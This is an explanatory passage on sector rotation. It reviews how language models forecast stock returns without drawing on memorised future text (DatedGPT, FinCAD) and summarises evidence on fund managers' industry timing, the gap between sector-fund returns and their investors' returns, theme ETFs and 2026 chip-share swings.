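The surest remedy is to train models only on text from before the period they will forecast. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. They tested each headline on the previous year's model, so a 2014 headline went to the 2013 model. This gave them eleven years of out-of-sample tests, instead of the year or two that most commercial models allow.

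Each model labelled headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. The simulated investor bought shares with good news and sold short those with bad news, holding each position for one day. Yan and colleagues compared this with using the newest model, which was trained on text from the later years, for the whole period. They also included PIT, a larger series of models that other researchers had trained on dated text.

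| Model | Sharpe ratio without future text | Sharpe ratio with future text |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT, after training to follow instructions | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Future text improved the results in all three cases, but DatedGPT kept nearly 90% of its Sharpe ratio without it. These small models can't memorize as much as the largest commercial ones, so memory could affect a stronger model's results much more.

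The ratio of 3.20 is before costs. The DatedGPT portfolio earned about 0.73% a day. An investor who replaced every position daily would trade about $4 for each $1 held long and $1 sold short, so the break-even trading cost is about 0.18% per dollar traded. Half the spread of a typical small company's stock is well below that, at about 0.11%, but price impact and borrowing fees would add to the cost. The study used about 22 headlines per trading day, so the portfolio often held only a few stocks, and a large fund could not have put much money into it.

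Researchers can also try to remove the influence of memory from an existing model. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, developed a method called FinCAD that does this while the model is writing its answer. It runs the model once with the financial data and once with only the company's name, the date and an instruction that brings out whatever the model remembers. It then combines the scores that the two runs give to each possible next word:

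adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with data − a × score from memory

Suppose the score for "buy" is 2 points higher than for "sell" when the model sees the data, and 3 points higher when it relies on memory alone. If *a* is 1, the adjusted gap is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, and the probability of "buy" falls from 88% to 73%. FinCAD sets *a* for each company and date. This value is high when the model is unusually confident about a date, and it should fall to zero for dates after the model's training cutoff, which its training data don't cover.

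To test FinCAD, Li and colleagues had language models read a summary of past prices and decide whether to buy, sell or hold. The simulated investor traded at the next opening price, paid trading costs and could not place orders too large for the market. For one model, FinCAD reduced the average simulated return for 2010 to 2020 by 67%. In 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, it changed the average Sharpe ratios of the three larger models by at most 0.10, which is consistent with FinCAD removing only memory.

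Li and colleagues also ranked eleven models by their results for 2010 to 2020 and again for 2025. Using the method raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.78 to 0.85. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because luck heavily affects a ranking based on one year.

Testing a language model only on data from after its training cutoff takes years. A model with a cutoff of January 2025 will have less than two years of such data by December 2026, which leaves a standard error of about 0.7 on its Sharpe ratio. By the time the record is long enough to judge, investors will be using newer models, and it will be unclear whether the old model's record applies to the new ones.

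### Where real gains could come from

The best evidence for language models is in reading news. The DatedGPT result covers eleven years and can't come from memory of later events. A language model can read every article about 500 companies before the next trade, which an ordinary investor can't do. The LASSO study of American industries also suggests that news spreads slowly between industries, so a model that works out which customers and suppliers an event affects might help an investor trade before others do.

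Machine learning has produced some gains for sectors too, in Miao and Polak's test and in the neural-network study by Zografopoulos and colleagues. The models in all these tests are weaker than the best ones available now, so a disappointing result from 2025 is a poor guide to what current models can do.

But much of language models' advantage in reading news may not carry over to sectors. In the DatedGPT test, when the model rated a headline good rather than neutral, the company's stock returned about 0.44% more the next day. If the company makes up 5% of its sector index, the extra return adds about 0.02% to the index, no more than the cost of switching between two large sector funds. News that affects a whole sector, such as a jump in the oil price or a new law on drug prices, moves the index much more, but many more investors are watching for it and can use the same language models.

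A fair test of sector news would use models trained only on text from before the test period, give them each day's news, and have them rank the eleven sectors. It would then trade sector ETFs on those rankings at the next opening price and subtract trading costs. None of the studies above ran this test.

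## How have investors who time sectors fared with real money?

Professional managers have chosen between sectors with real money for decades. In the United States, mutual funds, which pool many investors' money, must regularly report the shares they hold, so researchers can check whether a fund moved into a sector before that sector did well. Researchers can also study ordinary investors' choices through the money that flows into and out of sector funds.

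### Separating sector choice from stock choice

A fund that beats the market may have picked good sectors or good companies within them, and its overall return doesn't show which. Busse and Tong (2012), in *Mutual Fund Industry Selection and Persistence*, separated the two by replacing the return of each stock a fund held with the average return of its industry.

Suppose a fund has 60% of its money in one bank, which gains 5%, and 40% in one drug maker, which gains 1%. The fund earns 3.4%. If banks as a group gained 3% and drug makers 2%, a fund with the same 60/40 split between the two industries would have earned 2.6%. If the market gained 2%, the manager's choice of industries added 0.6 percentage points to the market's return, and the choice of companies added another 0.8.

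Kacperczyk, Sialm and Zheng (2005), in *On the Industry Concentration of Actively Managed Equity Mutual Funds*, measured something narrower, the gain from changing industries:

industry timing = this quarter's return at the latest industry weights − this quarter's return at the industry weights of a year earlier

Suppose a fund has raised its share in banks from 10% to 20% over the past year. If banks gain 6% in the next quarter and its other industries gain 2%, its timing gain is 0.4 points. A fund that always holds 20% in banks has no timing gain on this measure, even if banks do well every year, but Busse and Tong's method would count its steady holding as good industry choice.

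The timing measure is also flawed, because an industry's weight in a portfolio rises when its shares do. A manager who never trades will therefore seem to have moved into recent winners, and if those industries keep rising, the measure counts this as timing. Kacperczyk and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting the results for momentum in individual shares.

### Did managers' industry choices pay?

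Busse and Tong studied actively managed American funds and left out sector funds, whose managers have little choice of industry. An earlier version of their study, in Tong's *Three Essays in Financial Economics* (2010), covers 1980 to 2006. After adjustment for the market, company size, value and momentum, industry choice added about 0.3% a year to the average fund and stock choice about 0.9%, before fees and trading costs. Neither figure was statistically significant on its own. Industry choice therefore accounted for about a quarter of the average fund's alpha, or a third in the published version.

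The evidence for lasting skill is stronger. Tong reports that when the researchers ranked funds by the alpha of their industry choices in one quarter, the best tenth beat the worst tenth in the next quarter by an annual rate of 2.06%, counting only returns from industry choice. These rankings still had some predictive value after three years, compared with one year for rankings by stock choice. Skill at choosing industries also didn't fade as funds grew, probably because a large fund moves prices less when it buys a whole industry than when it buys one company.

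Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the best funds changed about 23% of their industry allocation every quarter and still stayed ahead. Momentum is harder to rule out, because a fund that always buys the industries that have recently risen also changes its holdings often. Adjusting for momentum in individual shares may not remove all the momentum in industries. Investors could buy recently risen industries themselves, without paying a manager.

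Kacperczyk and colleagues studied 1,771 diversified American funds from 1984 to 1999 to see whether managers who bet heavily on a few industries do better. They measured each fund's concentration by subtracting the market's weight in each of ten industries from the fund's weight, squaring the differences and adding them up. The average was about 6%, which is what a fund would score if it held 17 percentage points more than the market in one industry, 17 points less in another, and matched the market in the rest.

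| Funds | Alpha before fees, per year | Alpha after fees, per year |
|---|---|---|
| More concentrated half | 1.58% | 0.33% |
| Less concentrated half | 0.36% | −0.77% |

Most of the advantage of concentrated funds came from picking better companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration was associated with about 0.4% a year more from stock choice within industries and 0.3% more from industry timing. After fees, investors gained almost nothing over the market. When Kacperczyk and colleagues split the funds into tenths by concentration, none of the five most concentrated tenths had an alpha after fees as large as its standard error.

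The largest estimate of the value of industry choice comes from Avramov and Wermers (2005), in *Investing in Mutual Funds when Returns are Predictable*. They simulated an investor who chose among 1,301 American funds every month from December 1979 to November 2002, using economic variables to predict which managers would do well. The portfolio earned 2% to 4% a year more than it would have by always holding its average mix of industries, and the chosen funds beat their industries by another 3% to 6% a year. The managers' trades were real, but nobody had invested in this combination of funds. The simulation did use only earlier data to choose each month's funds, and Avramov and Wermers conclude that investors could have used economic variables to identify skilled managers in advance.

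Managers can also use sectors to time the whole market, by moving into technology or carmakers before a rise and into utilities before a fall. Jiang, Yao and Yu (2007), in *Do mutual funds time the market?*, looked for this in funds' holdings, which let researchers calculate a fund's beta on a given date from the shares it owned then. A fund with half its money in shares with a beta of 1.4 and half in shares with a beta of 0.6 has a beta of 1.0. If the manager moves three quarters of the money into the first group, the fund's beta becomes 1.2, and researchers can check whether the market then rose.

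Earlier tests based on funds' returns had found no significant timing skill, but Jiang and colleagues found that the average fund had some. The funds that timed the market well tended to concentrate on a few industries and rotate actively between them. Their sector rotation may partly have been a way of forecasting the market.

### Funds that promise to rotate

Most of those managers ran ordinary funds. Others sell funds built around sector rotation, sometimes with poor results. One American sector rotation fund trailed the S&P 500 by about 8.1 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2022. The index returned about 12% a year with dividends, so $10,000 would have grown to about $17,000 in the fund and $44,000 in the index.

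One fund's poor results are weak evidence about the rest, and a list of today's rotation funds would suffer from survivorship bias. Tactical funds, which move between shares and bonds, provide a broader sample. CXO Advisory describes a study of 617 such funds in the United States, Britain and Canada from 2000 to 2012. Only about 7%, or about 43 funds, showed statistically significant timing skill, and luck alone would produce about 31 at the usual 5% threshold. These managers chose between types of investment, which is closer to market timing than to sector rotation.

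Funds that use AI to pick investments have a short record. The economists Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren found in 2022 that American mutual funds run with AI beat similar funds with human managers but did not beat the market. The AI Powered Equity ETF, one of the best-known AI funds, opened in October 2017 and returned less than the S&P 500 from then through 2024. These funds mostly choose individual companies, so their results are only indirect evidence about timing sectors. Their early systems were also far weaker than current models.

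### What holders of sector funds earned

A fund's published return is what an investor would have earned by putting in one sum at the start and leaving it there. Most people add and withdraw money along the way, so their own returns depend on when they do so.

Suppose a sector fund gains 50% in its first year and loses 20% in its second. Its investors put in $1,000 at the start and add $9,000 after the first year's gain. By the end of the second year, the $10,000 they put in has shrunk to $8,400. The average dollar invested lost 14.7% a year, although the fund itself returned 9.5% a year.

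The fund research company Morningstar calculates both returns every year for American funds. *Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026) covers the ten years to the end of 2025. The differences in the table don't always match the returns because of rounding.

| Group | Funds' return per year | Holders' return per year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American stock funds | 13.3% | 12.8% | 0.4 points |
| All sector funds | 10.6% | 9.4% | 1.2 points |
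| Sector mutual funds | 9.8% | 8.8% | 1.0 points |
| Sector ETFs | 11.6% | 9.8% | 1.8 points |

At these rates, $10,000 in sector funds would have grown to about $27,400 for an investor who bought once and held, but to $24,600 at the return the average dollar earned. The gap was wider for sector ETFs than for sector mutual funds, perhaps because ETFs are easier to trade.

Sector funds also returned 2.7 points a year less than American stock funds before any effect of timing, a difference the gap leaves out. Investors in sector funds therefore lost more by holding those sectors instead of the whole market than by timing their trades badly. Some may have had good reasons, such as wanting the steady dividends of utilities, but those trying to beat the market mostly failed.

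Estimates of the gap between sector funds' returns and their investors' returns vary widely with the period measured. Investors trailed their funds by 4.4 percentage points a year in the decade to 2022, 2.6 in the decade to 2023 and 1.5 in the decade to 2024. Consecutive periods share nine years, so replacing a single year, along with some changes in the funds included, cut the gap by about 40% each time. Morningstar's *Mind the Gap 2024* reported that investors in the most volatile sector funds trailed their funds by more than 7 points a year. The 2026 edition put the gap for that group at 1.4 points.

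Ptak points out that a gap doesn't prove investors made bad decisions. Someone who invests part of every salary has little money in a fund during its early years. If the fund does best in those years, the saver's return will be below the fund's, even though the saver never tried to time anything. The size of the gap is also disputed. Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns*, estimate that poor timing costs mutual fund investors only 0.10% a year, compared with Morningstar's 1.2% for all funds. If they are right, bad timing may also explain much less of the gap for sector funds than it seems to.

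In another essay in the same thesis, Tong and Russell Jame compared the shares that small investors bought most heavily over six months with those they sold most heavily. Over the next six months, the shares they bought returned 0.54 percentage points a month less than those they sold, after adjustment for risk. About 0.34 points of that gap came from choosing the wrong industries.

Small investors tended to buy industries that had done well over the past two years. Momentum strategies usually rely on a shorter period, the past six to twelve months, and an industry that has been rising for two years may be near the end of its run. An industry's shares kept doing well in the first week after small investors bought heavily into it, and the losses came later.

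### Funds launched after the boom

Fund companies can make this problem worse by launching a fund when its theme is popular. In *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space*, Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2023) compared ETFs that track broad indices with specialised ones that track sectors or narrow themes. The specialised ETFs lost about 30% after adjustment for risk over their first five years, or roughly 6% a year. High fees did not explain the loss. Ben-David and colleagues concluded that the stocks these funds held were already overpriced at launch, because providers create funds around themes that have recently done well and attracted attention.

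CXO Advisory's summary of an earlier draft, which covered 1,080 American ETFs from 1993 to 2019, gives an average alpha of −3.1% a year for specialised funds and about zero for broad ones. The specialised funds' alpha was about twice as negative in their first five years, which fits the idea that the overpricing fades after launch.

These results apply much more closely to a new fund for one fashionable technology than to the large sector ETFs that opened in 1998. Those ETFs cover whole sectors of the S&P 500, and their providers did not design them around a recent craze. Morningstar's 2026 figures leave out every fund that opened after 1 January 2016, so they probably miss much of what investors lost in recent theme funds.

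### Chip shares in 2026

Chip makers' shares rose steeply in the first half of 2026, and the technology sector gained 19.8% in May. The PHLX Semiconductor index, the main index of chip shares, then lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

The timing of a strategist's warning matters as much as its direction. A 25% fall cancels a 33% rise, so if chip shares rose by 40% after a strategist said to sell and then fell by 25%, they would still be 5% above the price at which the client sold. Although the strategist correctly predicted a fall, the client would have been better off ignoring the advice unless the cash earned more than 5% in the meantime.

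Some strategists will also have been right by luck. If 40 of them each pick one of the eleven sectors at random to avoid each month, about three or four will have avoided technology at the end of September. To judge their skill, an investor would need all their earlier calls, with the period and benchmark for each.

The episode doesn't show whether trading rules work either. A rule based on the past year's returns would probably have held chip shares through the rise and into October. An investor who sold at the end of October would have avoided only the second monthly fall, which was roughly 13% if the two falls were about equal. A rule that sold expensive sectors might have avoided both falls but missed much of the rise before them. Which rule looks better depends mainly on whether the comparison starts in January or in September.

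### Why real results can understate a forecast

A fund can earn less than its manager's forecasts were worth, for several reasons:

- **Fees:** The more concentrated half of the funds in Kacperczyk and colleagues' study earned 1.58% a year above their benchmark before fees, and fees took about four fifths of that.
- **Mandates:** Many managers have to stay close to an index. If a manager may hold only 5 points more than the index in any sector, a correct forecast that banks will beat the rest of the market by 10% adds just 0.5% to the fund's return.
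- **Cash and withdrawals:** Managers keep some cash to pay investors who leave. In a year when shares return 13% and cash 2%, holding 5% in cash costs about 0.55 points. Investors often withdraw after losses, which can force a manager to sell a sector just when the forecast says to buy.
- **Fund size:** The economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that investors send money to successful funds until the advantage disappears. A trading idea that earns $3 million a year adds 3% to a fund of $100 million but only 0.3% to one of $1 billion. The manager may be as skilled as before, but the fund's investors will no longer see it in their returns.

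Holdings data avoid some of these problems because researchers can calculate returns without the effects of fees and cash holdings. But the data miss trades that a manager opens and closes between two reports, which could hide good or bad decisions.

These reasons explain less about ordinary investors' results. Someone who trades a sector ETF has no mandate, pays a low fee and never has to sell when other people leave the fund. Yet the gap between funds' returns and their holders' returns was wider for sector ETFs than for sector mutual funds.
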